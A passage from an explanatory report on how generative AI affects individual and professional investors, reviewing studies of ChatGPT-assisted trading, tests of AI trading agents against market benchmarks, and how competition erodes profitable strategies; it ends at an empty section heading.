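Estimates of how many investors do this depend on the question asked. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that 19 percent of 11,000 individual investors in 13 countries used AI to choose or change their investments, up from 13 percent a year earlier. Among Americans the share was 30 percent, according to eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025). *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026), a press release from the financial website Investing.com, puts the American share at 62 percent in March 2026. That figure counts anyone who had ever used AI to help with an investment decision.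 Only 24 percent did so regularly. The 938 respondents were also Investing.com users, who probably follow markets more closely than most investors.

About 65 percent of the AI users in that survey said the technology had improved their results, but nobody checked their accounts. The stock market had risen strongly in 2025, so most people who owned shares had made money whether or not they used AI. Investing.com also sells AI tools to investors.

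Professionals have adopted AI even more widely. The trade body AIMA found that 95 percent of fund managers used generative AI in their work, up from 86 percent in 2023, though some may use it only to draft emails (Pai, 2025, *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*).

Individuals differ a lot in how they use AI to research stocks. CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* describes a study of 1.7 million questions about stocks on a large Chinese AI platform. Of the people who asked them, 40 percent asked one question and 8.5 percent asked more than 20. People with financial knowledge tended to move on from general questions to company accounts and comparisons between competitors. Few users asked for a summary of a company's filings, although Wu Fan, one of the researchers, thinks AI is especially good at that.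 Users reacted badly to long or complicated answers.

### Trading after earnings calls

Because stock market data don't show whether someone consulted a chatbot before trading, Martin and her coauthors, Anne Chang, Xi Dong and Changyun Zhou, inferred it from how people traded after earnings calls. They had ChatGPT read 19 years of transcripts, averaging about 7,000 words each, and rate how positive each call was. They measured how closely the trades of individuals and short sellers followed the ratings. If individuals began to trade in line with ChatGPT's ratings only once ChatGPT was available, they were probably using it.

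After the release, individuals' trades followed the AI's reading up to 23 times as closely as before, according to the abstract in McGill University's *Accounting Academic Area Workshop Series* (2025). The multiple is large partly because individuals had hardly followed the reading before, and other estimates were smaller. But the timing was probably not a coincidence, because Koziatek reports that the link almost disappeared whenever ChatGPT was out of service.

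The AI's reading also predicted returns of 1 percent a month for a year after the call, while a standard method that counts positive and negative words predicted little or nothing. It also did better than FinBERT, a language model that many institutions used, because ChatGPT could take in longer documents. But ChatGPT was trained on text written after many of these calls, so its training data may have included how the companies fared. Signals like this also tend to weaken as more people trade on them, and an individual who buys after the price has moved won't earn the whole 1 percent.

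Short sellers moved away from the AI's reading after ChatGPT came out. They may have found less profit in a signal that everyone could now get, in which case the gap between individuals and professionals would be narrower. But they may have switched to better tools, and that would not narrow the gap.

A study by Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh, summarized by the University at Buffalo School of Management, found less trading on superior information and lower trading costs at the companies where AI could help most. The researchers scored companies by how much an AI could help a non-expert understand their filings, and those with long, complicated filings scored highest. ChatGPT's effect on trading was stronger for good news than for bad, perhaps because people react to bad news too quickly to consult anything. If so, AI helps individuals more with deciding what to buy than when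 to sell.

### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened, making them more expensive to trade. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that the effect was largest for companies with few institutional investors, few analysts and few foreign investors (foreign investors could still use AI). Some of the harm probably came through professionals. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

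Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) examined how the ban affected investors' portfolios, so their study comes closest to measuring actual results. According to the summary in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), the stocks in people's portfolios became more correlated and the portfolios more volatile, but their alpha did not change. ChatGPT therefore seems to have helped these investors diversify without helping them find better stocks.

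That still has some value. In the earlier example of a ten-stock portfolio, if losing the chatbot raised the correlation between the stocks from 0.25 to 0.35, the portfolio's volatility would rise from about 23 to 26 percent, which would reduce its long-run growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. As with robo-advisers, people who were already well diversified would gain little from the chatbot.

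### Better summaries help better readers

An experiment by Alex Kim, David Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Valeri Nikolaev and Eric So is the best evidence that AI analysis can widen a gap. As LeCompte explains in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, the researchers first asked participants questions to sort them into sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. They had ChatGPT write two summaries of each earnings call, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and experience of buying stocks. They then randomly gave each participant one of the two summaries or the raw transcript.

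Participants saw two similar, unnamed companies and predicted whether each one's earnings would rise or fall over the next year. They also divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two stocks and cash. The earnings calls used in the study came from 200 American companies between 2010 and 2022, so the researchers could compare the predictions with what happened.

Compared with raw transcripts, summaries that matched the reader made earnings forecasts 18 percent more accurate for sophisticated participants and 7 percent more accurate for the others, which widened the gap between the groups. In some other kinds of work, beginners gain the most from AI.

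These gains appeared only when the summary suited the reader. Someone who types a short question into a chatbot may get an answer written for a different kind of reader, unless they know to say how much finance they understand. Current models can ask about this or infer it from earlier conversations, so the problem may be smaller now than with the 2024 model in the experiment.

The experiment measured forecasts of earnings, not investment returns, and a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it. It also compared more and less knowledgeable participants with each other, so it doesn't show how either group would do against a hedge fund.

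### Hedge funds with the same tool

Hedge funds don't publish how they use AI, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from investment companies' quarterly reports of their shareholdings. For each fund, they measured how much of the change in its holdings they could explain with company facts such as size, past returns and analysts' recommendations. They then added ChatGPT's answers to questions about each company's earnings call, and used the increase in how much they could explain as their measure of the fund's reliance on generative AI.

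By this measure, 21 percent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40 percent in 2023 and nearly 60 percent in 2024. The measure could wrongly count a fund whose own analysts happened to agree with ChatGPT, but applying it to the years before ChatGPT suggests that this happened with only about 2 percent of funds.

Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more, after adjusting for risk, than funds at the 25th percentile. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals returned an average of 2.57 percent a quarter, compared with 0.35 percent for trades that disagreed.

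Large, older and more active hedge funds got these gains, but small, younger and more passive ones did not, and neither did other kinds of investment companies. Funds that had hired people with AI skills before ChatGPT's release gained much more than others. If small hedge funds with professional staff got no measurable benefit from ChatGPT, amateurs probably didn't either, at least with the models of those years.

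Larger funds and funds that were already performing well adopted AI sooner, so part of the difference in returns could reflect skill they already had. However, Sheng and colleagues found that the link between AI use and returns became stronger after the technology appeared. In an earlier draft, they also found that the advantage shrank when ChatGPT had more outages. They calculated returns from each fund's reported shareholdings, which leaves out fees and trades within the quarter, so the funds' clients may have earned less than the calculated returns.

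### When ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT outages give researchers a natural experiment because their causes, such as software bugs or power cuts at a data center, are unrelated to the stock market. If trading drops during an outage, compared with the same time on other days, the missing trades probably depended on ChatGPT.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, estimates the drop at about 10 percent of average volume across eight outages between February and August 2023. The drop began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that day, and larger among institutions than among individuals. Cheng, Lin and Zhao concluded that ChatGPT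 increases institutions' information advantage.

He studied individuals' trades during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. The study compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time on the previous five trading days. Individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent. As a check, He repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier and found no reliable effect.

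During ChatGPT outages, signs of disagreement among investors increased and stocks moved together less, as one would expect if ChatGPT gives many people similar answers about many stocks. One common pattern explained 17.0 percent of the variation in five-minute returns across the market at normal times and 11.4 percent during outages.

The shared answers don't seem to have been especially good. When individuals sold, prices continued to fall for several minutes but recovered within three to five days, so the sellers had overreacted. The recovery was weaker after sales during outages, which He takes as evidence that ChatGPT contributes to the overreaction. But that difference is statistically weak, and there was no similar pattern for purchases.

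In both studies, each trade moved prices less during outages, but the interpretations are opposite. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that fewer well-informed people were trading, since trades move prices more when traders know something. They also found that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run. In the second study, the proposed explanation is that fewer people were pushing prices in the same direction. The supporting evidence is that market-wide volatility fell by 27.5 percent during outages, more than twice as much as company-specific volatility. Both explanations could be right, because the first study covers all investors and the second concentrates on stocks that individuals trade heavily.

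The findings on trading costs also conflict. Spreads narrowed by 4.4 percent during the ChatGPT outages in He's study, but widened in Italy during the ChatGPT ban. Martin and her coauthors looked at the period after earnings calls, when there is a lot to read, and found that outages reversed the narrowing that followed ChatGPT's release. Overreaction in He's study was smaller at companies with more recent news, so ChatGPT may help when there is new information to analyze and do harm when there isn't.

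The cost is tiny for an individual either way. If a stock's spread is 0.1 percent, someone who buys $10,000 worth pays about $5 to trade, and a 4.4 percent change in that cost is 22 cents.

### Many investors, one analyst

Individual investors get similar answers from chatbots partly because so many people use the same one. ChatGPT reportedly accounted for 77 percent of visits to the 60 most popular generative AI tools in April 2025. Some people follow a single AI more directly. Retail investors had put about $27 million into copying one portfolio that uses Anthropic's Claude model (Sikder, 2026, *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*).

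Professionals' systems are more varied. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes a study of hedge funds that use AI to predict prices and choose trades. The average correlation between two such funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two funds without AI that followed the same broad strategy. Many of these funds probably build their own models and buy different data. Even so, the AI funds stopped outperforming other funds after 2017.

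Individuals also share AI analysis with each other, and the results depend on where they do it. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) used detection software to find AI-written posts about American companies on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets between June 2022 and December 2024. Seeking Alpha is a subscription site where editors review every article. WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum known for risky bets, and posts there aren't reviewed before publication.

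On Seeking Alpha, writers used AI more when they covered a company that was new to them or had little news coverage. After very positive AI-written articles, the share price rose by about 0.35 percent over the next week and did not later reverse. Individuals' trades in these shares also became better at predicting returns. On WallStreetBets, AI-written posts became more common after individuals had been buying heavily, and sharp price jumps followed. The chance of an extreme, lottery-like gain rose by 44 percent in the following week, but individuals' trades were no better informed than before.

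Writers chose when to use AI, so these results don't prove that AI caused what followed, but they suggest that the benefits go mostly to people who already had advantages. Seeking Alpha's average user has a household income of $321,000 and $1.5 million to invest.

### Fairer prices without better picks

As the theory of cheap information predicts, individuals can gain from fairer prices even if they never use AI. Suppose bad news in a company's earnings call makes its shares worth $98, but they still trade at $100. Someone who buys $10,000 worth without reading the transcript overpays by $200. If investors who use AI have already pushed the price down to $98.50, the same purchase overpays by only about $51.

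The benefit is largest for people who trade individual stocks soon after news. People who hold index funds gain much less, because a fund's overpriced and underpriced shares mostly cancel out.

Professionals may still earn most of the profit from correcting prices. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds' use of AI made prices more accurate but at first widened the information gap between investors. For a while, an individual might face smaller pricing errors but trade against better-informed people, losing less than before while the gap in returns stayed the same or grew. That is probably the best reading of the evidence up to 2024, since large hedge funds had measurable gains and the Italian portfolios showed only a reduction in risk.

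The individuals in these studies mostly had to find a document, decide what to ask and notice the answer in time. Lin expected institutions to benefit most from automatic, real-time analysis because they had the staff to set it up. Robinhood's planned standing instructions would give its customers a simple form of this analysis, so the advantage may now depend less on staff than on data and the quality of the instructions.

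## Do AI agents that trade by themselves beat the market?

Researchers have followed thousands of AI agents that place their own trades, and as a group these agents have not beaten the market. Most resembled the agents that an individual can run today. There is no comparable test of the agents that well-funded firms build for themselves.

### What an individual can run

In November 2025 Public, an American broker, launched software that builds a personal index from a written description. According to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025), a customer could ask for stocks that are cheap relative to their profits and resistant to tariffs. The fee was 0.49 percent, almost five times what the average index fund charges. In March 2026 Public added agents that watch the market, move money and place trades on a customer's instructions (Public, 2026).

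Besides Robinhood, Roberts lists eToro and Coinbase among the companies that let customers connect their own agents. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* adds Webull and notes that older brokers such as Charles Schwab and E*Trade are missing from the list.

These companies connect agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to use outside software. The broker offers tools for tasks such as looking up a price or placing an order, and the agent picks which to use. Robinhood counts almost 30 million uses of its tools a day, or about 200 for each agent account. Most of these are probably requests for data, since few customers would want 200 trades a day.

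Robinhood gives an agent a separate account, so it can lose only the money its owner puts there. The version inside the app needs the owner's approval for each trade unless they turn that setting off. Customers bear any losses from outside agents. Robinhood (2026) warns that it does not supervise or audit these agents and that they may misread instructions or act on old information.

### From data to order

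Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple agent that goes through the same cycle for every decision:

1. After the market closes, ordinary software collects prices, headlines and the state of the account.
2. The software writes all of this into one long prompt. The prompt describes the market's recent behavior, the agent's cash and holdings, and each of 56 large American stocks, with up to three recent headlines per stock.
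3. The language model replies with a list of orders, such as putting 8 percent of the account into one stock and selling half of another. An empty list means that it keeps everything.
4. The software applies the account's limits. Wang's agents could own at most ten stocks and could not bet on falling prices.
5. The orders go through at the next morning's opening price, minus trading costs.

The model's only role is to make the decision in the third step. The person who sets up the agent chooses the data, the limits and how often the cycle repeats. Wang's agents ran the cycle about once a week, while some cryptocurrency agents run it every five minutes.

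### Separating skill from exposure

The simplest way to calculate an agent's alpha is

alpha = return − [cash return + beta × (market return − cash return)].

Suppose the market returns 12.1 percent in a year, cash returns 3 percent, and an agent with a beta of 1.2 returns 14 percent. The expected return at that beta is 3 + 1.2 × 9.1, or 13.9 percent, so the agent's alpha is about 0.1 points. The owner beat the market by 1.9 points, but almost all of that came from taking more risk.

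An agent can trail the market and still have positive alpha. In Wang's 2026 test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returned 7.8 percent on average, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1 percent. The agents kept much of their money in cash, so their beta was only 0.35. With cash earning 3 percent, that exposure should have returned about 6.2 percent, which leaves 1.6 points of alpha. Wang's own calculation also subtracts the returns from favoring small companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners.

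An alpha of 1.6 points over less than a year could easily be luck. Telling the two apart takes many runs.

### Ninety-one runs without a reliable edge

Wang tested six models from four companies in three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the long decline of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The models ranged from Meta's tiny Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size ones such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run, one model traded $100,000 of simulated money for one period.

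Language models may remember what happened in 2020 or 2022. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna which way individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data, and it was right 75 percent of the time. Wang therefore replaced company names with codes and removed the dates in many of the runs, and the table shows the results of those runs.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, from worst to best model | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
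| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| The 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The agents lost less than the market in 2022 because they held less stock. In 2020 only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the S&P 500 fund, by favoring fast-growing companies. Owning all 56 stocks would have done even better, partly because Wang chose companies that are large today and had therefore done well.

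Wang could not distinguish any run's alpha from luck. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return, counting gains and losses from each source by their absolute size.

No single run showed significant alpha, but that is weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because a year of daily returns is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14 points would have been statistically significant. An agent with a true alpha of 3 points a year, which would be excellent, would need more than 20 years of trading to prove it. The average alpha across all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, so these agents as a group almost certainly had no useful edge.

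Each run contains far more trades than years, so individual trades provide another check. Only half of the agents' 9,101 buys and sells did better than the market over the following week. Wang also replaced each stock with a random one from the same industry, repeating this 1,000 times. Without skill, the agents' runs would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and they ranked at the 54th.

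Like many human investors, the agents timed the market badly in the 2020 crash. They had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at its low in March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

### News that arrived too late

If a company reports strong profits at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the American market closes, its shares usually open higher the next morning. Many tests of trading programs match news to prices by date alone, so the simulated program buys at the 4:00 p.m. price using news that came out at 4:05.

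Wang measured the effect of this error with a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good news about its profits or outlook and bets against it after bad news. When news was matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade in 2026, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. When each headline appeared at its true time and trades went through at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points, or $6.70. Most of the difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which went from earning 103.0 basis points each to losing 8.3.

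This matters to anyone choosing an agent by its record on past data. Robinhood suggests that an active trader could have an agent test a strategy on historical prices and then run it. A customer can't easily tell whether such a test used information from after the dates of the simulated trades.

Even with correct timing, the news did not reliably improve the agents' returns. The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with positive news. But when Wang took the headlines away from two of the models, their returns changed by only 0.3 points on average, which could be chance. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies made no reliable difference either. Prices had mostly reacted before the agents could trade, and Wang found no measurable profit left an hour after a headline appeared.

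These results cover small and mid-size models that answered one prompt a week, without tools or a long memory. They also cover only very large companies, whose prices adjust to news fastest. An agent that reads about small companies might find more chances to profit. Still, the tested setup is close to what many individuals will use, since GPT-5.6 Luna is an earlier version of the model Robinhood is offering for free.

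### Two fleets of users' agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) records what agents did for ordinary users. The researchers work at DX Research Group, which built both systems in the study. Companies usually publish flattering results about their own products, so the losses the paper reports are fairly credible.

In the first system, 3,505 funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each account's agent ran on Qwen3, a Chinese model, and chose among 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend on popularity. Only 16.2 percent of accounts ended in profit, and the median account lost about half its money.

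The contest charged a deliberately high fee of 2.3 percent on every trade. An agent that put its whole account into a token and then sold it all, and did this ten times, would have lost 37 percent of its money even if prices never moved. The agents also crowded into the same tokens, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same one within an hour.

Owners together withdrew 92 percent of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so the average dollar did much better than the median account. This may be because larger accounts lost less, or because some owners withdrew money that their agents never traded.

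The second system ran from June 2026 and let users build agents that trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. In mid-August, Barton and colleagues compared these agents with human traders on the same exchange, Hyperliquid.

| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money (4 days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade (4 days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
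| Accounts ahead (1 week) | 15% | 53% |
| Share of trades betting on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

The comparison is probably unfair to the agents. The human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, where successful traders are more likely to appear. More than half of them made money that week, which seems high given the records of individual traders elsewhere. The comparison also covers only four days. The agents closed 353 trades in that time, but trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together. Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the margin on the agents' 41 percent is about 13 points either way, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

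Other features of the record make the agents' results look better than they would in real trading. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money, and the simulation charged nothing for holding a position overnight and assumed that every order went through at the current price. It also let losing bets stay open about twice as long as the real exchange would. Even so, the agents lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, and would have lost $148,000 without trading fees. That loss is much stronger evidence against them than the comparison with human traders.

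### What the settings did

Owners' choices explained much of the agents' behavior. In the second system, owners set trading frequency, risk level, trade size, holding period and diversification on five-step scales. Each step up in risk added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage, the size of its bet relative to the money behind it. At a leverage of 5, a 1 percent fall in price costs 5 percent of the stake, and a fall of about 20 percent wipes it out.

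The agents rarely adjusted their leverage to market conditions. Their median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although prices moved almost six times as much in the most volatile ones. The median trade lost 0.11 percent in the calmest markets and 0.98 percent in the most volatile.

Agents that chased recent price gains and traded at the highest frequency held 11 percent of the positions but had 62 percent of the liquidations, in which the exchange closes a bet because losses have used up the money behind it. Agents that chased gains at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions. The settings may not have caused the whole difference, because reckless owners may choose the most aggressive settings and also write riskier instructions.

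There is also clear evidence that the design of the screen affected the agents' choices. The software showed each agent the three assets that had risen most. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had risen almost as much but wasn't on the list. Robinhood's list of big movers influenced human buyers in a similar way.

In the memecoin contest, owners who gave concrete, numeric instructions ended in profit 4.2 times as often as the median. Barton and colleagues don't define that baseline. It can't be the overall success rate of 16.2 percent, because 4.2 times that is 68 percent, and the most profitable group they describe, 87 owners who used only the settings and never the chat, succeeded 41 percent of the time. Still, instructions like "sell if the price falls 5 percent" seem to work better than ones like "be careful". The wording may be only part of the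 reason, since owners who write precise instructions may also know more about trading.

A fixed exit rule also helped. When Barton and colleagues recalculated 6,400 trades as if each had closed automatically at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain, the average result improved by 39 basis points. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the trades profitable.

Wang found the same pattern in the stock market. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent in cash when markets looked uncertain cut the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points, but no instruction improved its choice of stocks. The company Hygentra reports a similar result for four of its own agents in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 2,627 of their trades, 18 percent of which involved real orders. All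 four agents mostly kept to their limits, including the one that lost money.

That agent made more than half of the trades and lost an average of 0.043 percent on each. Since a purchase and sale cost 0.09 percent, it was slightly profitable before fees. The best agent earned 0.836 percent a trade, but it made only 178 trades, about an eighth as many, so its success could be luck.

Frequent trading is expensive on prediction markets too. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested an agent on replays of four Kalshi events. The agent ran on a very small, older model and made a trading decision every five minutes. It lost 2.77 percent, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13 percent. The agent lost slightly less per contract than the random program, about 5 cents against 6, but it traded 25 times as many contracts. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls made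 1.67 percent. Four events are far too few to rank strategies, but the results illustrate how small losses add up when an agent trades often.

### Does a better model help?

Barton and colleagues found that a better model did not help in the one direct comparison they made. They took 416 moments at which an agent had faced a decision, gave three frontier models the same information, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one available. The models' average shortfalls were statistically indistinguishable, all between 2.63 and 2.65 percent.

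The models did differ in consistency. When they had to make a trade, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its answer in 35 percent of cases when asked the same question again, and two Qwen models did so in at least 90 percent. The changed answers were no better or worse than the originals. That is what one would expect if the supplied information contained little that could predict the next price move, since even a more capable model could not make up for that.

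The comparison covered seven days of decisions over short horizons, all in one company's software, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for stronger models that can search for their own information or take longer to think.

### The account that returned 34.5 percent

Some results look much better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 34.5 percent return in a simulated account between March 11 and August 28, 2026, compared with 14.4 percent for an S&P 500 fund. The system combines two analyst agents, one for company news and one for the economy, with a program that buys the ten stocks whose prices have risen most.

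Throughout the period, the account traded on the fixed rules that take over when the language model's answers are unavailable, so the model did not make this money. The profit came from an old strategy, buying recent winners, which worked in that market.

The risk was also much higher. The account's largest fall from its peak was 26.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for the S&P 500 fund. The account also had a lower Sharpe ratio, so an investor willing to take that much risk would in principle have earned more by borrowing to buy the fund, before the cost of the loan.

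Jia and colleagues also calculated how the system would have done with the analyst agents switched on. The versions with and without them returned between 55.5 and 58.7 percent, and the differences could have been chance. Keeping a constant 5 percent in cash did about as well as letting the economic analyst decide how much cash to hold. The calculated returns are a reason for caution, because they were almost 26 percentage points higher than what the simulated account actually earned over the same dates. This was partly because the calculation let the program buy at the morning's opening price using information from later in the day.

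### What a single run can show

Live contests prevent future information from leaking into a test because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the American lab Nof1. It gives each of several leading models real money to trade without human help and publishes their gains and losses, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review of two seasons. Barton and colleagues describe a version in which six models each traded $10,000 on Hyperliquid.

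A live contest like this is a good way to find out whether an agent respects its limits, how much fees reduce its profits and what happens when something breaks. Hygentra's agents, for example, traded for 12 days in August without their automatic stop-losses because of a configuration error.

Live testing is a poor way to find the best model because each day happens only once, so the test can't be repeated. In Wang's repeatable tests, two runs of the same model over the same period, with different random starting points, ended 5.2 points apart on average. If six identical agents varied that much, the first and last would typically finish about 12 points apart, and the winner would look skilled. Contests that use leverage or volatile cryptocurrencies should produce wider gaps. Barton and colleagues found that shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn a loss of $88 into a gain of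 $21.

The same caution applies to the Robinhood customers who set agents against each other, and to the people who copied the Claude portfolio after it gained 19 percent. Someone who runs ten agents for a month and keeps the winner has mostly selected for luck. A better test would run each agent several times, compare it with an index fund and a simple trend rule, and calculate its alpha.

Agents have mostly done poorly in simple comparisons of this kind. Naja and colleagues' review of earlier benchmarks cites one in which most agents failed to beat buying and holding stocks over several months, and another in which the design of the surrounding system affected profits more than the choice of model did. There are exceptions, and Crowdfund Insider points to a January 2026 draft study, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, in which an agent beat the market.

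### The untested agents

None of these tests covers the strongest current models run as a trading firm would run them, with private data, fast news feeds and months of refinement. Wang describes an agent built around its own trading edge as a different kind of system from those in the benchmark. A firm that found such an edge would have good reason to keep it secret, so public tests may miss the most successful agents. Large hedge funds' gains with ChatGPT suggest that such agents could exist, although people at those funds still made many of the decisions.

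Progress in forecasting is another reason not to extrapolate too far from the poor trading results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, it was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

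Good forecasts alone don't make a profit, because a trader can pick winners and still overpay for them, as some Polymarket users did. An agent also has to detect when the price is wrong. An individual's agent that reads the same news as everyone else will rarely do that, but a firm's agent might do it more often if it has data nobody else has.

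## How quickly does competition wear away a profitable strategy?

An agent can profit from a mispriced share only until other traders' orders move the price to its correct level. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10.00 when good news makes them worth $10.50. Traders who spot this each buy 100 shares, one after another, and each order raises the price by 1 cent. The first buyer gains $50, the 25th gains $26 and the 50th gains $1.

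If another 50 traders act on the same signal without noticing how far the price has moved, they push it to $11.00. Once the price settles back at $10.50, the first 50 buyers have made $1,275 and the other 50 have lost $1,225, so together they have made $50, even though all 100 read the news correctly.

When the same kind of news keeps moving prices, traders learn the pattern and buy sooner, some before the news is out. If a slower trader keeps using the same strategy, the price has already moved when the order arrives.

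### What happened to published strategies

Finance journals provide a good record of this process because they reveal profitable patterns on known dates. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price gains. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it predicted would do best and betting against the fifth it predicted would do worst. Over the years covered by the original research, these strategies earned an average of 0.58 percent a month.

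Luck explains some of that decline. Researchers test many patterns and journals publish the ones that look good, so a few get in by chance. The effect of luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, while competition should start mainly after publication, on average 56 months later. Returns were 26 percent lower between those dates than in the original data, and 58 percent lower after publication. Luck therefore explains at most 26 percentage points of the decline, because some traders probably saw early drafts and began competing before publication. Publication explains at least the other 32.

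Trading data also show signs of competition. After a strategy was published, people traded the affected shares more, and short sellers bet more heavily against the ones its followers would avoid. The strategy's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, as they would if the same traders were using all of them.

*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) uses more recent data on about 200 published strategies. The table gives the median strategy's monthly return before trading costs, in basis points.

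| | All American stocks | Roughly the 3,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

Seven basis points a month is about 1 percent a year, which even low trading costs would wipe out. Chen and Welch attribute the decline partly to publication and partly to cheaper, faster trading, which made all strategies easier to exploit. McLean and Pontiff's result remained after they allowed for a general decline over time, so publication probably reduced returns separately.

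### ChatGPT's reading of the headlines

Language models gave everyone a new trading signal at about the same time. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, last revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended.

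Most of the news came out while the market was closed. By the time it opened, prices had usually moved in the direction GPT-4 predicted, so traders following the model could not profit from that first move. Prices then kept drifting the same way for a day or two. A simulated portfolio that bought companies with good news at the opening price, and bet against those with bad news, earned 34 basis points a day before costs. Its Sharpe ratio, the return for each unit of risk, fell throughout the period.

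| Period | Sharpe ratio, before costs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain this with a model in which the share price is an average of traders' opinions, with better-informed opinions counting for more. As more traders consult a language model, the price right after the news is closer to the language model's reading, which leaves less drift to profit from.

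They call the evidence suggestive, and the timing supports only part of their explanation. More than half of the decline had happened by 2022, but ChatGPT came out in November of that year and GPT-4 the following March. Professionals using earlier language models may have caused some of the early decline, or market conditions may have changed. The first figure also covers just three months. The later drop from 3.68 to 1.22 fits the spread of ChatGPT much better.

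Few individuals could have earned these returns even at the start. The strategy lost money if buying and later selling cost a total of 20 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited it.

*Trading with the Devil* (2025) examines strategies built on foundation models, large general-purpose models that users adapt to their own tasks. It reports that the strategies' Sharpe ratios fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The release of two well-known forecasting models in that period caused no sudden drop, so the decline seems to have come from gradual adoption.

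Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, estimate how much AI speeds this up. They calculate a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value:

half-life = 0.693 ÷ (natural rate of decay + extra decay caused by AI traders).

A signal that decays at the natural rate of 1.2 percent a month has a half-life of about 58 months. In Meng and Chen's model, the half-life falls to 18 months if 70 percent of institutions use AI and their signals resemble each other. That figure is a model estimate rather than a measurement, since Meng and Chen chose the inputs to match earlier research and tested the model on simulated data. But the ChatGPT strategy's Sharpe ratio fell even faster, halving roughly every 13 months between 2022 and early 2024.

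### When agents read the same news

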